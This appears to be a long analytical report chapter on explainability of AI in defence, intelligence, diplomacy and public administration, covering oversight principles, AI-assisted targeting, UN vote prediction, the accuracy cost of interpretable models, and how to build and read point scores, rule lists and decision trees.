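The AI Act does not apply to systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. The Act also does not affect the member states' powers over national security.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence service lends its risk model to the ordinary police, the Act applies to the police use, and the right to an explanation in Article 86 may apply too. The Act otherwise covers policing and border control, with exceptions. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 also does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Such systems are subject mainly to principles that defence and intelligence bodies have set for themselves.

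### Defence and intelligence principles

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One is that AI should be "traceable", which means that the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, and that its methods, data sources and documentation can be audited. A department could meet this standard without explaining any individual output.

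Its standing has weakened as of 2026. The department does not appear to have withdrawn the principles, but a January 2026 memo made faster adoption the priority. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that this memo "apparently" removed a separate requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. That claim is probably too strong, because Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) described the requirement as existing policy in July. The requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's defence bill for 2027 would order the Pentagon to revise that directive. Ordering a revision would make little sense if the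 directive had lapsed.

The directive has a larger gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it governs weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. The House bill would extend the directive to mission planning.

NATO adopted a principle of "explainability and traceability" for AI in 2021. Under this principle, AI applications are to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and the alliance or its members are to have ways to verify and assess them. The allies kept the principle when they revised their AI strategy in 2024, and it still appears to be in force. It is a political commitment, so no court enforces it, and the word "appropriately" lets each ally decide how much its officers need to understand.

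American intelligence analysts work under more exact standards that predate the current interest in AI. The present version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 dates from 2015 and also appears to be in force. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, separate information from assumptions, consider alternative explanations, and explain why a judgement has changed since the last report. It also defines words such as "likely", which means a probability of 55 to 80 percent.

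An analyst who relies on a black box would struggle to meet this standard. If a model gives a ship a score of 0.8 for carrying illegal arms, she can report where the data came from and how often the model has been right, but not how much of the score comes from evidence about that ship and how much from an assumption that ships on its route tend to be smugglers. She could treat the score as a tip and look for her own evidence. Her report would then explain her own reasoning, and how the model produced the score would no longer matter much. This takes time, and it works only if there is other evidence to find.

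### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to solve this problem technically. Its explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was meant for intelligence analysts who have to decide which of a system's recommendations to pass on, and for operators who send out autonomous vehicles and need to know why the vehicles behaved as they did. Some teams built neural networks that produced explanations along with their answers, others built models that were easier to understand from the start, and still others used a readable model to approximate a black box. A separate group studied the psychology of explanation.

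*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) is a retrospective by the programme's managers and evaluators. About 12,700 people took part in user studies across all the teams, and they preferred systems that explained themselves to systems that gave only an answer. Explanations improved people's performance when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and they helped more when the AI was wrong. They could also hinder people, because reading them takes effort.

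The programme's researchers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user. This was worth establishing because the military had hoped for a general toolkit. However, most of the participants were members of the public working online without supervision, so the results are weak evidence of how explanations would help an officer with only a minute to decide and lives at stake.

### AI-assisted targeting and the hearing of September 2026

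On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none from the Defense Department.

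*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the critics' central claim that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions, because AI shortens the time in which anyone can intervene. Their concern also covers weapons that do not pick their own targets, since a person may approve every strike without having a real chance to question any of them.

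The background to the hearing was the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites senior officials who said that the military used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. This average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, since planners may have prepared many of them months earlier and several teams could work at once.

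On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The New York Times, citing officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible. According to Defense One (2026), the preliminary finding was that the building had once belonged to an adjacent military base but had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change.

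Defense One infers that Maven lets targeting run faster than people can validate it, but Just Security cautions that the extent of AI's contribution to the school strike is not yet clear. That caution seems right. Planners presumably had more time to prepare for the opening day, when the school was hit, than for any later day, and an outdated record could have misled a staff that used no AI.

The number of people involved is a better argument for the witnesses' concern. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an Army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If 20 people produce as many targets as 2,000 once did, each target gets far less human attention, and there are fewer people who might remember that a building is now a school. Those 20 people may also rely too much on the machine. In an experiment on identifying aircraft,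 Horowitz and Kahn found that this tendency varied with people's knowledge of AI.

Supporters of these systems reply that the speed is valuable and that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decision about what to shoot. Retired general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. The same speed could also protect civilians if someone used it to check recent satellite images for new fences and playgrounds.

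An explanation of the usual kind probably would not have saved the school. If a model had recommended the building because a database listed it as part of a base, a faithful explanation would have cited that listing, and an officer in a hurry would have found it convincing. She would have needed to know how old the record was. Directive 203 similarly requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, and a targeting system could show when the record was last checked next to each recommendation.

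A bipartisan bill would require human oversight of any intentionally lethal use of AI-enabled weapons, with an exemption for missile defence, according to Axios. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify every AI-generated target with a source that does not use AI. This check is a sensible substitute for an explanation that nobody has time to read. But a non-AI source is not necessarily independent, and if it is the same outdated agency file that the AI system used, it will confirm the system's mistake.

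### Predicting votes at the United Nations

Diplomats face less time pressure, but they also want to know what other states will do, and other states have reasons to hide it. *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanzel and Voelsen, 2022) reports an attempt to predict this. SWP, Stanzel and Voelsen's institute, worked with the German Foreign Office to train a model to predict which states would change their vote from one year to the next on recurring, disputed human rights resolutions in the UN General Assembly. Its features included past votes, regime type, membership of regional groups and international organisations, diplomatic capacity and economic data. The researchers trained the model on sessions 49 to 72 and tested it on sessions 73 and 74.

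Their main example is a Russian-led resolution of 2019 that started work on a new cybercrime convention, which Germany and its allies opposed. An earlier version had passed the year before by 94 votes to 59. The model listed 37 states as likely to change. The researchers struck out the United States, Canada and South Korea, because anyone who knew the dispute could see that those three would not move. The result for all 193 members was as follows:

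| | Changed its vote | Did not change |
|---|---|---|
| On the list of 34 | 21 | 13 |
| Not on the list | 19 | 140 |

The forecast was right for 161 states, or 83 percent, but predicting no change for every state would have been right for 153, or 79 percent. The list itself is a fairer test. About 62 percent of the 34 states on it did change, compared with about seven states, or 21 percent, expected in a list of the same size drawn at random. The model therefore did better than chance, but it missed almost half of the changes.

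A list like this could show a foreign ministry with few diplomats which governments to contact first. Stanzel and Voelsen also suggest that the resolution could have been rejected if the ten listed states that voted yes had backed away, but their own numbers do not support this. If all ten had voted no, the earlier vote would have been 84 to 69. If the twelve listed states that abstained or stayed away had also voted no, the resolution would still have passed by 84 to 81.

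The model's output also gave no guidance on what to say in those calls. Benin was on the list, and a German ambassador would want to know whether Benin's government disliked the resolution, was under pressure from an ally or had simply missed votes before, since each reason would require a different conversation. Explaining the model's output would not necessarily help, because no ambassador can change features such as regional group and type of regime. Stanzel and Voelsen also found that the model seemed to work differently for different countries, and they could not say why.

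The written comments on cybercrime that 61 states had sent the UN before the vote were better evidence of their reasons. Some referred approvingly to the Council of Europe, whose existing convention the Russian proposal threatened. The researchers thought it might be easier for a person to read the 61 statements than to have software do it. However, a government's public reasons, like a model's, may be plausible without reflecting how it reached its decision.

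A second experiment used a language model from the company Aleph Alpha. Given a short summary of a 1931 German diplomatic instruction about a planned customs union with Austria, the model wrote five continuations. One absurdly had Germany wanting to keep Austria out of the union. Another suggested bringing in Czechoslovakia, an idea that played little part in the German files of the time. The company's service did not let users examine how the model worked, but this hardly mattered here because a diplomat can judge a suggestion on its merits, but she has to take a forecast that Benin will change its vote on trust or check it against other evidence.

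### Language models and foreign-policy choices

The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* tests what language models would advise a state to do. Researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 400 short scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In each scenario, the model has to choose one of two or three possible responses. The researchers first called the states only "Actor A" and "Actor B", then substituted the names of real countries, which produced 66,473 observations.

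In the escalation scenarios with two options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17 percent of the time and a Llama model about 45 percent. Both recommended escalation more often to France and the United Kingdom than to the other countries shown. Newer models have replaced these, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but a ministry could run the same test on any model it is considering buying.

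The benchmark scores measure a model's leanings, so they do not show that 17 percent is better than 45 percent, since some crises may call for force. If a model's advice changes when only the country's name changes, then the name influenced the advice. Changing everyone's recorded gender gave similar evidence about causes in Rotterdam's welfare model.

The test cannot show why the name mattered. The model may have relied on the fact that France and Britain have nuclear weapons and forces they can send abroad, which might be relevant to the advice, or on a cliché about former empires. A minister would accept the first reason but not the second. If asked, the model would give a fluent explanation, but researchers have found that such explanations often leave out what influenced the choice.

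## Measuring what an interpretable model costs in accuracy

Offices often hear that they must accept worse predictions to get a model their staff can read, but they can check this on their own data. The accuracy loss from interpretability is how much worse the best interpretable model performs than the best model of any kind, on a stated performance measure. If the best model of any kind is interpretable, the loss is zero.

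How much accuracy an interpretable model loses can depend on how accuracy is measured, even in the invented benefits model. Its formula flags only applicants who both reported income late and recently changed address, because nobody else scores more than 0.3. A one-line rule, "flag anyone who did both", flags the same people, so it is just as accurate. But suppose the office can investigate only half of those flagged. The formula ranks applicants with an earlier overpayment (0.8) above those without one (0.6), while the rule treats them all the same. If earlier overpayments predict fraud, the office would then find less fraud on average with the rule than with the formula.

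### The case against the trade-off

DARPA's call for proposals for its explainable AI programme included a chart that showed more accurate kinds of model as less explainable. Rudin points out that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. She also doubts that a fair experiment could produce such a chart, since the experiment would have to compare something like a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, still describes the trade-off between accuracy and explainability as widely assumed, but argues that it is not fundamental.

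Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, debts and late reports. She writes that when such data are properly prepared, there is often no significant difference between complex models and much simpler ones.

Data preparation is central to Rudin's argument. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from inspection reports, free-text trouble tickets and accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came from reading a model's results, noticing mistakes in the data or in the team's assumptions, and processing the data again. The most accurate final models were simple ones with features the team had built along the way.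 A contest on a fixed dataset leaves out this stage, where being able to read the model helps most.

A sceptic could reply that the team might have used a readable model to clean the data and then trained a black box on the result. That would be sensible to try, and Rudin herself accepts using black boxes to find out what level of performance is possible. More broadly, she says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box, despite having worked in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. This is testimony from one researcher, though a well-placed one. She also suspects that many researchers never try to build an interpretable model because they expect it to fail.

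Complex models can also lose accuracy in use. COMPAS, the reoffending tool, needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one error. With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73 percent. Not every error changes a score, but clerks have far fewer chances to make one when a model has only three inputs.

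### The Rashomon set

There is also a mathematical argument for expecting good simple models. It starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as follows:

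R(F, θ) = all models f in F for which L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

The Rashomon set contains every model f in a class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, for which L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ. L(f) is the model's average error on the training data, L(best) is the lowest error that any model in F achieves, and θ is the tolerance. If the best model gets 10 percent of past cases wrong and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model in F that gets 11 percent or fewer wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F.

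In the invented benefits model, three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of applicant. An office can flag or not flag each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose that the eight kinds are equally common and that the formula's flags are always right. A rule that gets one kind wrong then has an error rate of 12.5 percent. If θ is 12.5 percentage points, which is far too generous for real use, the Rashomon set contains the perfect rule and the eight rules that differ from it on a single kind. The ratio is 9/256, or about 3.5 percent.

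Suppose that 1 percent of a class of 100,000 models are good, meaning that they would perform almost as well as the best one on new cases. Suppose also that 526 of the 100,000 are simple and that these are scattered through the class at random. Each simple model has a 99 percent chance of not being good, so the chance that none of the 526 is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent. That leaves about a 99.5 percent chance that at least one simple model is good. Reaching the same probability would take 5,156 simple models if only 0.1 percent of the class were good, and 104 if 5 percent were.

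The office still has to pick a good simple model using only past cases. This is easier when there are few candidates, because fewer bad models can look good by luck. Semenova and colleagues prove limits on how misleading the past cases can be. With 526 simple models and 10,000 past cases, their formula implies with 99 percent probability that the lowest training error rate among the simple models will be at most 1.5 percentage points plus the tolerance above the best complex model's error rate on new cases, and at most 2.4 points below that rate.

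Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not scattered at random, so they replace that assumption with two conditions. First, every good complex model must have a simple model that gives similar outputs. Second, models with similar outputs must have similar errors. A larger Rashomon set has room for more separate groups of models with similar outputs, and each group contains a simple model, so a larger set must contain more good simple models.

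### Where the argument stops

Nobody can observe a model's errors on future cases, so the office cannot measure the set that matters most. It will also struggle to verify the two conditions. The second can fail for yes-or-no decisions, because a small change in score, such as from 0.49 to 0.51, can flag an applicant who was not flagged before.

The 1 percent figure in the illustration is also very generous. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites Semenova's finding that even large Rashomon sets make up only about 10⁻³⁷ percent of all the models in the class. At that share, a random draw of 526 models would have no realistic chance of including one from the Rashomon set. The case for simple models then depends entirely on whether they lie close to complex ones, which varies with the problem.

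A good simple model can be hard to find even if one exists, because there are so many candidates. With only 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ decision trees of depth four. Heile and colleagues' program, PRAXIS, lists nearly all the near-best small trees for a dataset, using much less time and memory than earlier methods. An office could use such a list to choose a tree that leaves out a contested feature, such as a change of address, and see at once how much accuracy is lost.

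Semenova and colleagues suggest an easy way to gauge whether searching for a simple, accurate model is worthwhile. The office runs several standard methods on its data, and if they all perform about equally well, there are probably many good models, some of which may be simple. Noise in the data is another encouraging sign. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that simpler models can be expected to do well when a dataset is suspected to be noisy, and on 19 datasets the share of good models was larger in simpler model classes. Records of human behaviour are usually noisy, since someone may miss a court date because a bus was late.

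Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, looked for near-best models across several classes at once, including small optimised trees, boosted trees, neural networks and linear models. A model counted as near-best if its error was within 5 percent of the lowest error found. Across the three datasets they describe in detail, the optimised trees qualified on the COMPAS data about reoffending but not on the breast cancer or car ratings data.

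This test is strict when the best model is very accurate, because 5 percent of a small error rate is a very small margin. A tree could fail the test and be wrong in only a few more cases per thousand than the best model. A failure also doesn't rule out a readable model of another kind. But it does show that a simple tree is not always among the best models, so an office has to check.

### Predicting reoffending

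The COMPAS result fits earlier evidence. Rudin reports that a list of three if-then rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules in data, although an experienced clerk might have written similar ones. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* likewise cites a model that uses only age and criminal history and is no less accurate than COMPAS.

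Matching COMPAS would mean little if a better black box could beat it. Rudin points to studies in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate across many definitions of reoffending and many types of crime. Ewald and colleagues' result supports the same conclusion, because they judged their trees against the best of several kinds of model, not against COMPAS.

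Much of this evidence comes from records that ProPublica collected in one Florida county, so it provides fewer independent confirmations than it seems to. Two equally accurate models could also both be mediocre. If nobody can predict rearrest well, a court has reason to give any such score less weight, and the case for paying for a secret one is weak.

### What the benchmarks show

The INSEAD article summarises a study by researchers at INSEAD and the University of Antwerp that compared models on nearly 100 tabular datasets. In almost 70 percent of them, a more explainable model was as accurate as the black box. That supports Rudin's claim that this is often the case, but the black box did better in about 30 percent.

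Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) made a more rigorous comparison in *TabArena*. They reviewed 1,053 datasets by hand, kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks, and tried up to 200 settings for most kinds of model. One of the models they tested was the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a readable curve for each feature and for some pairs of features. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 15.0 percent lower than the tuned explainable boosting machine. The same gap was 9.4 percent for XGBoost and 7.8 percent for CatBoost, which both combine many decision trees, as Rotterdam's model did.

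For yes-or-no predictions, "error" here means how often a model ranks a pair of cases incorrectly. If the explainable boosting machine ranks the riskier of two cases first 80 percent of the time, its error is 20 percent. If the best method's error were 15 percent lower, it would be 17 percent, and the method would rank 83 pairs in 100 correctly instead of 80. The best method differs from one dataset to the next, and even the overall leader trailed the best method for each dataset by 6.4 percent.

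A newer kind of black box has widened the gap. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance, so it can use an office's past cases to predict new ones without further training. The version that Erickson and colleagues tested led on smaller datasets but could not handle more than 10,000 training cases. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports results on all 51 datasets, where the new version beats every other model in a single pass. A slower variant leads all models outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 points on the Elo scale, which means it would win about three comparisons out of four. Elo ratings do not measure the margin of each win, so a model can have a large lead even if most of its wins are narrow.

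Rudin's 2019 claim needs some updating, because the best black-box models now outperform interpretable ones on tabular data on average. But an office can learn little from that average about how the models would compare on its own data. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that on a breast cancer dataset, logistic regression, a weighted sum of the features, ranked 85 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 83 percent for CatBoost, 77 percent for XGBoost and 89 percent for a version of TabPFN. On a wine dataset, all four models ranked every pair correctly.

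Erickson and colleagues also did not build new features for the datasets, and they say doing so could change the ranking. Rudin's grid project made its gains when building features. The Erickson study also left out data that change over time. A benefits office trains its models on last year's applicants and scores this year's, so it should test them on applicants from a later year than those it trained on.

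### Images, sound and free text

The accuracy gap is much larger when the input is not a table. INSEAD Knowledge lists face recognition, medical images, toxic-content detection and air cargo screening as areas where black boxes may be superior or even the only feasible option. In an image, a single pixel means nothing on its own, so a short formula over pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin agrees that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but maintains that designers can build some forms of interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy.

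An office can sometimes avoid the problem by turning documents into features. A caseworker, or a language model that a caseworker checks, could record whether a letter mentions an eviction, and an interpretable model could then use that fact. Using a language model still involves a black box, but its task is small enough for a person to check the result against the letter. This approach does not work for a task such as recognising a vehicle in a satellite photograph, because the recognition is the whole task.

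### Two public-policy tasks compared

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) measured both accuracy and people's understanding on two tasks of the kind governments face. One used 1,044 records to predict which Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer tutoring to up to 25 percent of the students. The other used about 21,600 sales to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect up to 25 percent of the houses.

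The researchers removed postcodes from the housing data, although these had been the most important features. Postcodes correlate strongly with race, and participants who did not know the area could not have made sense of them. They then trained three kinds of black box and four kinds of interpretable model, trying many settings for each. Their main measures were accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, and precision at 25%, the share of correct flags among the quarter of cases that a model scores highest. The most relevant results were these:

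| Task | Model | Type | Accuracy | Precision at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | XGBoost | Black box | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Students | Logistic regression | Interpretable | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Students | Decision tree | Interpretable | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Houses | XGBoost | Black box | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Houses | Random forest | Black box | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Houses | Logistic regression | Interpretable | 0.88 | 0.75 |
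| Houses | Decision tree | Interpretable | 0.86 | 0.78 |

In the student task, choosing logistic regression for interpretability lowered accuracy by 1 point and did not reduce precision. A school that tried only a decision tree would have wrongly concluded that an interpretable model had to perform much worse.

In the housing task, the best accuracies were again almost equal, at 0.89 and 0.88, but the best precision at 25% was 0.85 for a black box and 0.78 for an interpretable model. The two interpretable figures come from different models, so assessors using one model could not have had both. Only XGBoost had the black-box advantage, since the random forest did no better than the decision tree.

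To measure understanding, Bell and colleagues ran a separate online study for each task, each with 168 participants. Participants in the student study worked in education, and those in the housing study worked in property rental and leasing. Each participant saw one black box and one interpretable model in random order, and learned which features mattered most to each model overall. For the black box, some participants also saw a chart, made with a tool called SHAP, of how much each feature had contributed to a particular output. For the interpretable model, participants saw its formula or a diagram of the tree.

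Participants had to predict the model's output for a given student or house and name the feature that had the most influence on the model overall. There was no statistically significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models on either task. Participants in both studies rated the interpretable models as more confusing, and those in the housing study also felt they understood the interpretable models less well. Many participants who were shown the tree diagram picked the feature at the top as the most important, although they had information showing that it was not.

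Bell and colleagues conclude that a black box may be both the most accurate and the most explainable choice. Their study gives this limited support. The black box participants saw was a random forest, not the more precise XGBoost model. The researchers admit that the second question was confusing because it showed a single house but asked about the whole model. Finding no difference in a roughly ten-minute survey of a few hundred people also does not show that there is none.

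The study also measured whether people could predict a model's output, which is different from whether they could catch its mistakes. A participant who knows that expensive houses tend to be large and well built can often guess the output without knowing how the model works. An applicant who disputes a decision needs the actual calculation and somebody who can read it. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that printing a formula is enough to make a decision understandable.

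### How to measure the cost

An office that wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model should start by putting equal effort into the interpretable model and its black-box alternative. In Erickson and colleagues' results, XGBoost with default settings had an Elo rating of 1229, slightly below the tuned explainable boosting machine at 1236, but tuning raised XGBoost to 1409. Someone who favors either kind of model could therefore get the answer they want by tuning only that one. The office should also try several kinds of interpretable model, as the student task shows, and make the final comparison on recent cases that neither model has seen.

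Next, the office should choose a measure that matches how it will use the scores. If assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, mistakes far down the list do not affect which houses they inspect, so precision at 25 percent is a better guide than overall accuracy. The right cutoff depends on how many houses assessors can inspect. If they could inspect only 10 percent, XGBoost's precision would be 0.95 and logistic regression's 0.94, so the gap would shrink to 0.01.

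The office can then convert the gap into cases. Out of 1,000 houses, the assessors inspect 250:

- XGBoost: 0.85 × 250 = about 212 correct flags and 38 wasted inspections
- Decision tree: 0.78 × 250 = 195 correct flags and 55 wasted inspections

The interpretable model correctly flags about 17 fewer expensive houses. To find 212 expensive houses with the tree, the assessors would have to inspect about 272 houses instead of 250, and probably a few more, because precision tends to fall further down the list. Using the interpretable model therefore requires at least 22 extra inspections per 1,000 houses.

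This number should have a margin of error, but Bell and colleagues do not give one. If the office had tested the models on only 1,000 houses, a rough 95 percent margin would be 17 flags either way, so the true gap could be anything from almost zero to about 35. With 21,600 test houses, the margin would shrink to about 4. Researchers usually get a more exact margin by redrawing the test cases at random about a thousand times and measuring how much the gap varies. This method also accounts for both models scoring the same houses and making many of the same mistakes.

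A second measure of the gap is recall at 25%, the share of all expensive houses that end up in the inspected quarter. About a quarter of the houses in the data were expensive, so precision and recall should be nearly equal. They are close for the random forest (0.78 and 0.77) and logistic regression (0.75 and 0.74), but not for XGBoost (0.85 and 0.77) or the decision tree (0.78 and 0.70). Tied scores might explain the tree's mismatch, since a small tree gives many houses the same score, but ties are less likely to explain XGBoost's. If the recall figures are right, the best black box leads the best interpretable model by 0.77 to 0.74, a gap of seven or eight houses rather than 17.

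### Who should decide whether to pay

Data scientists can estimate the 17 flags, but they aren't trained to judge how much each one matters. In the housing task, a wrong flag wastes an assessor's morning, while in a benefits office it puts an innocent person under investigation. Higher stakes strengthen the case for the black box, but they also make it more important that the 38 people it would still wrongly flag can find out why.

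The vendor is a poor judge, because a company that charges for each prediction could lose its business to a formula that anyone can copy. Rudin sees policy as the only way around this problem. One modest policy would require every bidder with a black box to report how well an interpretable model performs on the same test after the same amount of tuning. The head of the office is better placed to judge, but may care more about correct flags than wrong ones because few of the wrong ones appear in the annual report.

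Somebody who answers to the public, such as a minister or a city council, should therefore make the choice openly before the system goes into use. They need the accuracy gap expressed as a number of cases, its margin of error, and a breakdown by group, since the errors may fall mainly on some people. Bell and colleagues found that accuracy in the student task varied with sex and with parents' education. It would also make sense to ask claimants, who might reasonably prefer either fewer wrong flags or better explanations.

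Under the French rule described earlier, an authority that cannot explain how an algorithm processed a person's case may not let the algorithm decide alone, however accurate it is. In other cases, choosing an interpretable model sacrifices little or no performance. A school with the student data would get the same precision from logistic regression as from XGBoost, so it would need a good reason to choose XGBoost, which it could not interpret.

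## Building an interpretable model and reading it correctly

An office that wants an interpretable model can choose among several forms. With a point score, an official adds up small whole numbers on a card. A rule list or a small decision tree is a short series of questions, and an additive model is a set of curves, one for each feature. An official can work out a case by hand with any of them, but each is easy to misread in particular ways.

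### Point scores

Doctors use a card called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, use it as their example of the form. The card gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. A table then turns the total into a risk:

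| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of stroke | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 18.2% |

A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, so her risk is 8.5 percent. Without the stroke she would have 2 points and a risk of 4.0 percent.

A panel of experts chose the CHADS₂ points, but an agency with past cases can have software choose them. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) explains why the obvious method, fitting an ordinary weighted sum and rounding the weights, works badly. In the paper's example, the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the first feature counts no more than the third and half the features drop out. Doubling the weights before rounding would give 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which is closer to the original proportions, but there are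 endless multipliers to try.

Their program works in three steps:

1. It searches for a small set of features whose weighted sum predicts the past cases well.
2. It looks for other sets of features that do almost as well.
3. For each set, it tries a range of multipliers and rounds the weights one after another, choosing each rounding so as to keep the predictions accurate.

This produces a pool of cards within minutes. Liu and colleagues print two that predict whether a breast lesion is malignant, and these rank about 85 and 86 percent of pairs of patients correctly. For a 50-year-old woman whose lesion is oval with a clear outline, the first card subtracts 2 points for the shape and 5 for the outline, which gives −7 points and a risk of 6.0 percent. The second gives no points for an oval shape, subtracts 5 for the outline and adds 1 for being 45 or older, which gives −4 points and a risk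 of 9.7 percent. A doctor who tells her that the oval shape lowered her estimated risk is therefore correct only if the estimate came from the first card.

An office can also impose its own limits, such as no more than five features, or no points off for a late report. Ustun and Rudin's method finds the best card within those limits and proves no better one exists for the past cases. If that card predicts badly, the office knows its limits caused the problem, not a poor search. The office should also check that the card is calibrated, so that about 8.5 percent of the people whose card shows 8.5 percent go on to have the outcome.

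Point scores suit offices where many people must assess cases quickly using yes-or-no facts whose effects roughly add up. In the invented benefits model, the effects do not add up, because a late report and a change of address count only when they occur together. A scorecard that gave 2 points for each of those facts and 1 for an earlier overpayment, and flagged anyone with 4 or more, would still flag exactly the same people as the formula. But someone with a late report and an overpayment would have 3 points and seem close to being flagged, even though the formula gives her the same score as someone with only the overpayment.

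### Rule lists and sparse trees

Rule lists handle combinations better. CORELS, the algorithm behind the three-rule list that matched COMPAS, comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. The list they print predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
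2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The official goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. A 22-year-old with two prior offences gets a yes from the second rule. A 19-year-old man with no record gets a yes from the first, while a 19-year-old woman with no record gets a no. Many courts would object to that difference, and a judge can spot it in a few seconds. The list also has abrupt age cutoffs, so a man with two prior offences goes from high-risk to low-risk on his 24th birthday.

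To build a list, CORELS starts with a stock of candidate conditions that occur often enough in the data. It then looks for the ordered list with the lowest cost:

Cost = share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects more than 1 percent of past cases. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm discards whole groups of lists at once.

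Suppose again that the eight kinds of applicant in the invented model are equally common and that the formula's flags are always right. The list "if late report and change of address, flag; otherwise do not" makes no mistakes, so its total penalty is 0.01, for its one rule. Now consider the lists that begin with a rule about earlier overpayments. Half of all applicants had one, and the office should flag only a quarter of those, so the rule makes the fewest mistakes by not flagging them. It is then wrong about one applicant in eight, and later rules cannot correct this because they apply only to the remaining applicants. All lists that begin this way therefore have a penalty of at least 0.125 + 0.01 = 0.135, and the algorithm can discard them without examining them.

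When no candidates remain, CORELS has proved that its list is the best one, but only for the past cases and the conditions in the stock. Angelino and colleagues report that it usually finds the list within seconds and completes the proof in about 10 minutes. They also warn that the lists are not fit for making policy, because the lists do not show what causes reoffending or account for the consequences of wrong predictions.

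A decision tree is also a series of questions, but each answer determines the next question. The invented model, written as a tree, would start with the question about the late report and go on to the change of address only if the answer is yes. This tree has three end points, called leaves. A sparse tree has few leaves, and software can search for one in the same way as for a list, with a penalty of λ for each leaf.

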